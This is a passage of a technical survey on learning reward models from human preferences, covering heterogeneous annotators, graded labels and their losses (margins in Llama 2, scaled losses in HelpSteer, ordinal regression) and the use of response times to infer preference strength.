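An even split can come from an indifferent population or a firmly divided one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that when annotators have to choose one option, disagreement may come from lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices can't reveal how much the reward gap varies between users. The proof covers M-estimators, which fit a model by minimising an average loss and include most practical training methods.

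Two choices from the same person provide much more. Let p be one person's probability of choosing A. The pooled win rate is the average of p. If people answer the same question twice, independently, the share who choose A both times is the average of p², so

share choosing A twice − (win rate)² = variance of p

In the indifferent population, 25% of people choose A twice and the variance is 0. In the divided one, 50% do, and the variance is 0.25, the largest possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses each person's answers to two different questions, which also show which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the whole distribution of annotator types if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and some mild conditions hold.

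Another option is to ask people for the best of three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population whose values follow a joint normal distribution, as in Thurstone's full law, and proves that best-of-three choices identify the correlations, which pairwise choices don't. Take three answers that are equally good on average, so that every pair splits 50–50. If people's values for them are independent and equally variable, each answer wins a third of the three-way choices. If A and B are near-copies that appeal to the same people, C wins half and A and B about a quarter each, though every pair still splits 50–50. Three-way choices also determine the averages up to a common unit, but they can't detect fluctuations shared by all the answers, such as those caused by a person's mood. The result relies heavily on the assumption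 of a normal distribution, which fits badly if the population consists of two opposed camps.

Neither method necessarily recovers average value when the camps differ in strength. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, tackle this directly by asking the same person to repeat the same comparison. What they need is each person's log-odds, which can be written as a series:

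ln(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

One choice per person is enough to estimate the average of the first term, and d choices each are enough for the first d terms. If A wins W of a person's d comparisons, the estimate for that person is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Averaging these estimates over many people gives the average gap, except for the terms after the first d. In the decisive version of the ten-person example, with personal gaps of 2 and 10, the estimate wrongly favours A with up to seven comparisons per person and switches to B at eight.

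Aiyer and Shao prove that, for a fixed η, the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must get right. An algorithm needs only a constant number of repeats per person on average if it stops at random and gives later terms more weight to compensate. That is still more than most datasets contain. In Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one comparison.

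The repeats must also be independent, because a person who remembers the earlier answer and gives it again adds nothing.

### A common unit for different people

The total of 14 in favour of B assumes that one unit means the same for all ten people. If a unit for B's supporters is worth less than 0.3 of a unit for A's supporters, A has the higher total. The philosophical objection is that nothing in people's choices could establish that their units are equal. Multiplying all of one person's values by 10 would not change that person's choices, even between gambles. On this view, the strength of one person's preference relative to another's isn't a hidden quantity that better data would uncover.

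The models with noisy choices avoid the objection by assumption. Gölz and colleagues and Aiyer and Shao all give everyone the same η, so how much a person's choices waver becomes the common unit for measuring how much they care. A person who decides everything quickly and firmly then counts as caring more than a hesitant person with just as much at stake.

A more explicit reply is to rescale each person's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each annotator would pay for better answers by the standard deviation of those amounts. If everyone's standard deviation is 2, the preferences in the example become 0.5 and 2.5, and B wins by 7. But if it is 1 for A's supporters and 5 for B's, each preference counts as 1, and A wins by six to four. Rescaling keeps the differences in strength among one person's preferences but removes any overall difference between people. This is sensible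 if some people simply use bigger numbers, but unfair if they have more at stake. Whitfill and Slocum justify rescaling by citing their result that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing, but that result doesn't cover using a separate constant for each annotator, which changes how much each one counts.

One could also reject strength altogether and count every person equally. The 60% win rate is then the result of a vote, which the majority is entitled to win, rather than a poor measurement of total value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this view some support when they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The Pell Grant case is the obvious counterexample. Hardly anyone needs an exact way to compare preferences between people to see that affording college matters more than skipping a paragraph. A reward model that follows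 Borda count also isn't a straightforward majority vote, because a typo in a copy of one response can change the winner.

Pooling can treat people equally without counting heads. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them. If one answer is worth 2 to each of two people and another is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the sums are equal, but the products are 4 and 3. Multiplying the second person's values by 10 makes the products 40 and 30, so the order stays the same even if people's values are in different units. But adding 10 to the second person's original values makes the products 24 and 33, which reverses the order. The result therefore depends on where each person's zero is, which comparisons between answers don't reveal.

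Whitfill and Slocum take the developer's preference as the target, which mostly avoids the question. This is coherent and probably close to what companies do, but it changes what annotators have to report. A high-income annotator who says they would pay almost nothing for information about the Pell Grant may be honestly reporting their own needs. But the developer needs the annotator to estimate how much the information matters to the student who asked, and then has to decide how much weight to give that student.

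## Training on graded answers such as slightly better and much better

Graded labels would have let the ten people who compared answers A and B show that B's four supporters cared far more than A's six. If the six say that A is slightly better and the four say that B is much better, the dataset records this difference, which binary choices and the win rate leave out. Grades also help with the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof, who agree on which answer to each prompt is better but care about different prompts. One would write "much better" for the first prompt and "slightly better" for the second, and the other would do the reverse, so their datasets would no longer be identical. This works only if each developer uses the words in the same way for every prompt.

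Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" only rank preferences by strength. To train a reward model on them, developers have to choose how "much better" should affect the gap between the two answers' rewards, or learn this from the data.

### Four ways to use a grade

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three losses that developers already used and proposes a fourth approach. In the formulas below, g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, so the plain loss is −log σ(g).

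The first method subtracts a margin term m from the gap:

−log σ(g − m)

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 4 between two answers gives the same loss as a gap of 1 without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap for longer.

Scaling multiplies the loss by a weight w:

−w · log σ(g)

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the comparison into the dataset.

A soft label turns the grade into a probability p that the chosen answer is the better one:

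−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest when the gap g equals the log-odds of p, so training reduces any larger gap. Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace soft labels to a 2024 report on Apple's language models, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades. The corresponding target gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A developer who chooses the probabilities also sets the ratio between the target gaps for "much better" and "slightly better".

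Ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories, learns this from the data. It assumes that an annotator perceives the gap with some logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the result. Thresholds, written ζ, separate the ranges. A grade that runs from ζ₁ to ζ₂ has the probability

σ(ζ₂ − g) − σ(ζ₁ − g)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Training adjusts the thresholds and the network together. The idea of modelling graded comparisons is much older than reward models. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, credit the statistician Alan Agresti with a related model in 1992.

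The table compares the methods on a pair labeled "much better", with a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a soft label of 0.95. The thresholds at which "slightly better", "better" and "much better" begin are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The push is how strongly one comparison raises the gap. The last column gives A's score minus B's after unlimited training on the ten people's labels. For "slightly better", it uses a margin of 1, a weight of 1 and a soft label of 0.75.

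| Loss | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 5 | A minus B for the ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| Soft label | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.82 | 0.08 | −0.43 |

The scaled loss puts B ahead and the margin loss puts A ahead, even though the two losses look almost the same at a gap of 1. The scaled loss works like a weighted vote. A gets six votes and B gets twelve, so A trails by 0.69, the size of the log-odds of six to twelve. The margin loss keeps A ahead because the push from one comparison can never exceed 1. B's four supporters can push with a total of at most 4, and A's six supporters push harder than that until A leads by 0.31. As long as "slightly better" has a margin of 1, no margin for "much better", however large, would put B ahead.

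Ordinal regression and the margin loss have the same formula for the top grade. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its probability is σ(g − 2.5), which is equivalent to a margin of 2.5. The methods differ on the lower grades. In ordinal regression, "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, and training moves the gap towards the middle of that range from either side. The margin loss always raises the gap, even when it is already too large for the grade.

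The distances between learned thresholds are still multiples of annotators' inconsistency, as on Thurstone's scale. Suppose 88% of annotators rate A at least "slightly better" than B, 50% rate it at least "better" and 12% rate it "much better". Ordinal regression then places the first threshold 2 units below the pair's reward gap, the second at the gap and the third 2 units above it. If annotators wavered half as much between grades, the thresholds would be twice as far apart. If they never wavered, any three increasing numbers would fit.

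Grades add a set of reference points that all prompts share. If judgements fluctuate more on medical questions than on recipes, the grades for medical pairs will be more spread out. A model that allows for unequal noise could detect this from grades but not from binary choices.

### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's engineers introduced the margin term for the chat models released in July 2023 and described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators picked one of two answers and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. The engineers wanted the reward model's scores to differ more when the answers differed more, so they tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and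 the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators about which answer was better.

| Grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

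The margins raised accuracy by only about half a point on average. The largest gain, 1.6 points, was on the pairs with the highest grade, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important for improving the chat model. Large margins slightly lowered accuracy on the near-ties. These figures measure how often the reward model picks the right answer, so they don't show whether the gaps between its scores match the grades any better than before.

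Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin term pushed scores towards a high and a low extreme, and that larger margins did so more strongly. This fits the formula, which sets no upper limit on the gap between two answers' scores, even when one is graded only "slightly better". They suggested more work on calibrating rewards, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts in the scores.

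A separate test gives some support for reading the reward model's scores as a measure of quality. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7, and answers with higher ratings received higher scores on average. This supports the order of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the size of a difference in score matches the size of the difference in quality.

Meta dropped the margin term a year later, explaining in its July 2024 report on Llama 3 that the term's benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. One plausible reason is that grades help a reward model mainly by marking which comparisons are clear-cut. With enough comparisons, the network can learn this from how consistently people choose between similar answers.

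### Scaling the loss at Nvidia

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia used a much smaller dataset, HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they introduced the scaled loss and compared it with the plain and margin losses on the same data. Several annotators compared each pair of answers and chose among three grades of preference in each direction. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

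Before training, the researchers used the grades to clean the data. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and took their rounded average as the overall grade. They discarded the 10% of pairs whose three labels were still more than two steps apart and the 22% whose overall grade was zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training. The researchers then used the grades 1, 2 and 3 directly as margins or weights.

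The reward models started from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The main test was RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. Wang and colleagues also built the three losses into DPO and evaluated the resulting policies on two tests in which an AI judges their answers.

| Experiment | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, RewardBench | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
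| Reward model trained on ratings first, RewardBench | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| DPO policy, Arena Hard | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| DPO policy, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |

The scaled loss came first on RewardBench both times, about one point ahead of the plain loss. This is modest evidence, because with 2,985 comparisons and an accuracy of around 92%, each figure has a standard error of roughly half a point from sampling alone. The lead was also uneven. Without prior training on ratings, the scaled loss beat the plain one by 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 on safety, but lost by 1.9 on reasoning. The policies were practically tied, since their Arena Hard scores have confidence intervals of nearly three points in each direction.

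Even if scaling clearly performed better, we would learn little about the size of the gaps. Suppose 76% of annotators prefer A, and every annotator calls the preferred answer "much better". The weights in the scaled loss cancel out, and the gap settles at 1.15, as it would without grades. With a margin of 3 instead, it would settle at 3.8. Scaling mostly changes which comparisons influence training the most, so it may improve accuracy without making the gaps a better measure of preference strength.

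Training on ratings of single answers worked just as well. The same annotators had scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and a reward model trained to predict these scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench. An advantage of ratings is that 4 means "perfectly helpful" for every prompt, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. Wang and colleagues' best model, which combined both kinds of data, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

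Nvidia kept the scaled loss for its next dataset, which covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier comparison as the reason. The new dataset has 40,476 pairs, still a small fraction of Meta's collection. Nvidia's choice doesn't really conflict with Meta's, because grades could easily be more useful when there are few pairs to train on.

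### Learned thresholds on three language models

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all the older losses depend on numbers that someone made up. They tested three versions of ordinal regression, which replaces those numbers with thresholds learned from the labels. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "A is better" mirror those for "B is better". The asymmetric version learns the two sets separately. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each threshold that the reward gap is on the wrong side of, without assigning a probability to each grade.

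They trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gave six combinations of model and training data. They tested each combination on two benchmarks, for twelve settings in all. The benchmarks were RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single word. The table shows each loss's average accuracy on each benchmark over the six combinations, and how often each loss came first.

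| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression most often scored highest, but older losses did better in four settings. Three of these used Mistral, where scaling scored highest twice on RewardBench and the margin loss once on RM-Bench. The fourth used Zephyr on HelpSteer2, where soft labels scored 3.9 points higher than symmetric ordinal regression on RewardBench.

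The asymmetric results are a reason not to read much into such differences. Symmetric thresholds are a special case of asymmetric ones, which add only three parameters to a model with billions. Yet the asymmetric version scored more than three points lower than the symmetric one on both benchmarks, and fell behind the margin and scaled losses. Overfitting from three extra parameters seems unlikely to explain this. Every run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies from run to run, and a lead of one or two points may well be within that variation.

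Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the scores and thresholds can grow together without limit if the data are separable, meaning that every training gap falls within the range of its grade. Separable data cause the same problem in plain reward models. When the researchers trained without a penalty, the outer thresholds kept growing until the end, so they added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ at 1, the thresholds settled quickly. With λ at 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps before settling, and the researchers excluded models saved during those jumps from their evaluation. The data can thus determine the relative spacing of the thresholds, but their overall scale depends on λ, which the developer picks.

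Ordinal regression also predicts the grade itself, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise that the predicted grade was within one step of the true one about 85% of the time on HelpSteer3 validation data. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the predictions were within one step 72.5% of the time and exactly right 29.7% of the time. A model that always predicted a tie would be within one step on about 55% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and exactly right on about 22%. The reward model has learned something about strength from the grades, but its predictions are far from precise.

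On the same test set, adding thresholds to a finished reward model worked much less well. Afsharrad and colleagues froze models trained with the older losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. The best of these models was within one step only 48.7% of the time, which is worse than always predicting a tie. This is probably because they fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, where the models had already learned to produce unusually reliable gaps. On those pairs, the margin model with added thresholds was within one step 77.8% of the time. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test of the older losses.

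### Smaller errors or a smaller unit

Afsharrad and colleagues' benchmark tables leave out the plain loss, so they don't show whether training with grades is better than training without them. A separate experiment, which trained Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2, does include it. The plain reward model ranked the wrong answer first in 433 RewardBench comparisons, while the model trained with symmetric ordinal regression did so in 282, 35% fewer.

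Ordinal regression also made smaller errors. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse answer an average of 3.83 points above the better one. For ordinal regression the average was 0.50, a reduction of 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model makes mistakes mostly on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence, and that this would make it safer for training a policy.

The unit of reward is arbitrary, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps it small. The largest error fell from about 20 to about 2.5, a factor of 8, and the average error fell by a factor of 7.6. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 8 would produce nearly the same change without correcting any mistakes. It wouldn't make policy training safer either, because it has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by 8.

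Testing whether the errors became milder requires dividing their size by the typical reward gap on pairs that the same model gets right. If that gap also shrank by a factor of 8, the 87% reduction reflects only a change of scale. Rescaling does not affect the number of errors, so the fall in that number is better evidence for ordinal regression, though it comes from one pair of models.

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every grade in the training data one step up or down. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the benchmark hardly depends on the grades. A one-step change can turn "slightly better" into a tie but never reverses a preference, so the labels keep most of the information about which answer is better. When they moved only three-quarters of the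 grades, accuracy was 80.8%, almost four points lower than when they moved all of them. More noise shouldn't improve a model, so this is another sign that differences of a few points can arise by chance.

### When binary choices rank better than grades

Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, discarding grades makes a ranking more accurate. They rank items by counting points. With binary data, an item gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. With graded data, it gains or loses as many points as the grade indicates.

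Suppose the better of two answers wins 60% of its comparisons. Annotators call their choice "slightly better" (1 point) half the time and "much better" (3 points) the other half, whichever answer they picked. After 100 comparisons, counting wins has about a 98% chance of putting the better answer ahead, while adding up the points has about a 96.5% chance. Adding up points would take around 26% more comparisons to be as reliable. The grades only add noise here because they don't depend on which answer is better or by how much.

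Xu and colleagues build this feature into their model. If γ is the true difference between two items, the probability of a grade k, which is positive when the first item wins and negative when it loses, is proportional to

exp( φ(γ) + ψ(k) ) for a win and exp( −φ(γ) + ψ(k) ) for a loss

Here φ is an increasing function, and ψ(k) depends only on the size of the grade. The difference γ affects which answer wins, but once the winner is known, it doesn't affect the grade. Given enough comparisons, binary counting must then make fewer mistakes, and its error rate becomes negligible next to that of graded counting as the number of comparisons grows. With few comparisons, graded counting can still do better. The disadvantage of graded counting also comes from the counting method, since a statistician who knew this model to be true would ignore the size of the grades and lose nothing by having collected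 them.

A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose annotators use the label "much better" 70% of the time when they pick the better answer and 30% of the time when they pick the worse one. One graded comparison is then worth more than three binary ones.

The reversed example is closer to what happens with chatbot answers. If the size of a grade were unrelated to the true difference, a reward model would agree with annotators equally often at every grade. In Meta's experiment without margins, agreement rose from 54.5% on "negligibly better" pairs to 79.1% on "significantly better" ones. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agree with each other more often when the answers are more distinct. The proof is correct, but its central assumption looks false for this kind of data.

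Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on film ratings from the website MovieLens. They turned each user's ratings into graded comparisons between films, counted 70% of them, and predicted which film the remaining users would rate higher. Binary counting was more accurate, and the difference was highly significant. But this test measures only whether a method predicts the preferred film, so a method that takes strength into account can do worse on it while working as intended. For the ten people, adding up grades puts B ahead by 12 points to 6, yet the best guess about which answer another person from the same population prefers is still A.

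The result matters for scaled losses, which resemble graded counting. If annotators choose between "better" and "much better" more or less at random, the weights make training noisier without improving it. How much grades help therefore depends on how consistently annotators use them.

### How annotators use the grades

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured how consistently annotators graded answers, using a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their version penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so "A much better" against "B much better" counts nine times as much as "A slightly better" against "B slightly better". The raw labels had a kappa of 0.49, which is moderate. Kappa rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels per pair and removed pairs with widely spread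 labels, and to 0.88 when they also excluded ties.

The higher figures mostly reflect the filtering, since removing labels that disagree raises agreement. They are weak evidence of how reliably a new annotator would grade a new pair. Kappa also combines agreement on which answer is better with agreement on how much better it is, so two people who always pick the same answer but never the same grade could still get a fairly high value.

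In HelpSteer2, grades agree closely with the ratings of single answers, with a correlation of 0.90 between a pair's grade and the difference between its two helpfulness ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated both answers immediately before comparing them. Someone who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 1 is unlikely to choose "slightly better". The comparison does add some detail to the ratings, since annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

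The meaning of each grade depends largely on the annotation guidelines. Nvidia's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting, or for matters of taste, when both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If everything else is tied, annotators should prefer the shorter answer. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, when only one follows all the instructions, or when there are major differences in readability.

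These rules correctly give the spelling mistake the lowest grade and the dangerous medical advice the highest. But they don't separate a wrong dose from a wrong film release date, because either error makes an answer incorrect, so the correct answer is graded "much better" in both cases. The grade reflects the kind of flaw more than its consequences. A longer scale would help only if annotators were also told to consider the stakes. The top grade also has no upper limit, so even ordinal regression can estimate how far beyond the last threshold a pair lies only from the noise in the labels and what the network learns from similar pairs.

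Different groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI labelled the general, science and coding parts, and annotators from the company Translated labelled the multilingual part. Scale AI's annotators most often chose labels near "better" in one direction or the other, while the multilingual labels clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also mention that the multilingual prompts may be easier, which would leave smaller differences between answers.

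HelpSteer2, the earlier dataset, makes the first explanation less convincing. Scale AI supplied the annotators for it too, the labels also clustered around the middle, and the prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. That favours the prompts as the cause, although Scale AI could have changed how it trained annotators in between. Both groups would have to grade the same pairs to separate the two explanations.

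With a loss that uses grades, smaller reward gaps for the multilingual pairs are correct if those pairs really are closer in quality. But if the annotators are just more reserved, a reward model that gives the grades the same meaning in every language will learn gaps that are too small for Chinese or Korean prompts. The policy would then earn less reward for improving its answers in those languages, even where the improvements matter just as much to users.

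## Inferring strength from response times and agreement

Graded labels depend on what each annotator means by a word like "much". Response times and agreement between annotators avoid that problem because nobody has to describe how strong a preference is. But both can vary for reasons unrelated to strength.

### Why fast choices tend to be strong ones

Psychologists explain the link between speed and strength with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Someone comparing answers A and B gathers evidence gradually. The running total moves towards A at an average rate v, called the drift, but fluctuates randomly. The person picks A if the total reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a. For preferences, the drift is the difference in value between the answers, so evidence builds up faster when their values are further apart.

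Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model in which

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = a · tanh(av) / v

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. At v = 0 the average time is a². The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2av, so only the formula for time adds new information. In the table, a is 1. The last two columns, which follow from the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues, give the number of comparisons needed to estimate the drift to a fixed precision, relative to the number needed when the drift is 0.

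| Drift | Win rate | Average time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 746 | 4.0 |

Raising the drift from 2 to 4 increases the win rate by less than two percentage points but nearly halves the response time. Response times therefore help most with lopsided pairs, where choices give the least information about preference strength.

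Response times can also separate preference strength from caution. An annotator with a drift of 1 who doubles the threshold picks the better answer 98.2% of the time, just like one with a drift of 2 and the usual threshold. But the cautious annotator takes four times as long, 1.93 units of time against 0.48.

Response times can't separate how much people care about a choice from how skilled they are at making it. If practice halves the random fluctuations in the evidence, choices and response times are exactly what they would be if the drift and the threshold had both doubled. The estimated drift is also large when people quickly spot an obvious typo and small when they choose slowly between two treatments for a serious illness, even if they care more about the treatments.

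### What response times can identify

Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer wanted to learn preferences from response times without assuming the full drift-diffusion model. *Time will tell* (2021) assumes that the difference in value between two options fluctuates around a true average, and that people pick whichever option is better at that moment. If the fluctuations can follow any distribution, choice frequencies aren't enough to tell even which option is better on average.

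Their example is a choice between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20 units. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they prefer the safe option 60% of the time. But when they prefer the gamble, the difference in utility is often larger, and the gamble has the higher average utility.

Their key assumption is that response time depends only on the size of the momentary difference, with larger differences giving faster choices. The exact relationship can remain unknown. They prove that A is at least as good as B on average if, for every time t, people are at least as likely to have chosen A by then as to have chosen B. This works because a choice made by time t implies a momentary difference above some size w, and

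average difference = ∫₀^∞ [P(difference > w) − P(difference < −w)] dw

If A is ahead at every t, the expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average.

The test is often inconclusive. In the gambling example, most choices are for the safe option but the fastest are all for the gamble, so the test favours neither and avoids a mistake. It would also be inconclusive for the ten people who compared A and B, because B's four supporters have stronger preferences and would answer first, and A's six supporters would outnumber them only later. To work out that B is ahead by 1.4 on average, an analyst would have to know how much faster people decide when the difference is 5 than when it is 1.

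If we further assume that the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, we can also use response times to tell which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose A beats C with a win rate of p. The momentary difference then exceeds twice its average exactly as often as it falls below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. The response time for a difference of twice the average is therefore the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of A's wins have occurred.

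For example, suppose A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The relevant percentiles are the 25th for A's winning times and the 11th for B's. If these are 3 and 4 seconds, A's lead over C is larger than B's, even though B beats C more often. A single link function would imply that B's lead is larger. The comparison of times allows the noise to differ from pair to pair, as long as the relationship between time and difference stays the same.

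Reward datasets are far from meeting these conditions. Each pair would need many timed choices, and *Time will tell* warns that researchers would have to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading. The paper also acknowledges that people can choose quickly between options of similar value, for example when one is better in every respect. It accounts for this by allowing each pair its own pattern of fluctuations. This may be enough to recover the order of the options, but not to measure the strength of the preference. If readers always reject a typo quickly, the momentary difference must be large every time, so its average must be large too.

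### Response times in reward learning

If picking A counts as +1 and picking B as −1, the drift-diffusion model implies that

average choice / average time = v / a

When each pair is compared only once, there are no repeated response times to average, so Sawarni and colleagues train a model to predict the average time from similar pairs. Errors in those predictions would normally distort the learned rewards, so they design a loss that cancels the effect of small errors to a first approximation. In synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one on images, the method estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. It assumes that everyone shares one reward function. It also needs an estimate of how long people spend taking in the options, which can vary from one text to another.

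In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that everyone shares a reward function. They prove that one timed choice from each of many anonymous people is enough to estimate the average preference. The estimate gives faster choices more weight. With a threshold of 1, a choice has a weight of 9 if it is made after 0.1 units of time, 1 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after a full unit. For a large population like the ten people, the estimate would correctly put B ahead.

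The method depends on everyone having the same threshold, which provides a common unit for comparing people that choices alone can't supply. If thresholds differed, impatient people, who stop at a lower one, would count as caring more. An accidental click after a tenth of a unit of time would also outweigh dozens of careful choices. Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from the data and discuss adjustments for cases where it varies. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. With more data, the error of the choice-only method levelled off above zero, while the new method did about as well as one given the true threshold. None of these data involved language models.

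*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new kind of person from examples in the prompt. It proves that binary choices alone aren't enough to adapt to every possible set of preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

Echenique and colleagues write that standard alignment datasets don't yet record response times. But MultiPref does record how long each annotation took, and Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test a method with weaker assumptions.

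### Ranking comparisons by strength

Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times, not their lengths. It can also use any other signal that tends to rise or fall with preference strength. It works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons, for example by annotator, so that slow and fast readers stay apart.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. For response times, this means from fastest to slowest.
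3. Add an artificial item, called the anchor, to the bottom of each ranking and fix its score at 0.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings probable under a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

A Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, an item's chance of coming next is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the items still left. The items here are whole comparisons, and each one's score is its reward gap g, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For a group of two comparisons with the stronger preference first, the probability of the ranking is

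e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. Ranking every comparison above the anchor pushes each gap above zero, so the model learns which answer the annotator preferred. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the loss (minus the logarithm of this probability) is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases.

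A group with a single comparison leaves only

e^g / (e^g + 1) = σ(g)

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't.

An ordering of differences can in theory determine a cardinal scale if the options are varied enough, much as in Debreu's result. But if the reward model ranks every comparison correctly, the gaps between its rewards can keep growing until training stops, as in Bradley–Terry training.

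### Testing ResponseRank where the true values are known

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model recovers preference strength. They draw random pairs of items and correlate the true size of the difference in utility with the predicted size. The result doesn't depend on the unit or zero of either scale. It also ignores which item is better, so a model that reverses every preference but gets the relative distances right scores 1.

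They take a value clearly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned something about distances, but a model that has learned only the order of the answers can also get a value well above 0. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 3, and such a model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The true distances are 1, 2 and 3, the predicted distances are 1, 1 and 2, and the correlation between them is 0.87. A model that gets better at ordering answers will usually improve on this measure too.

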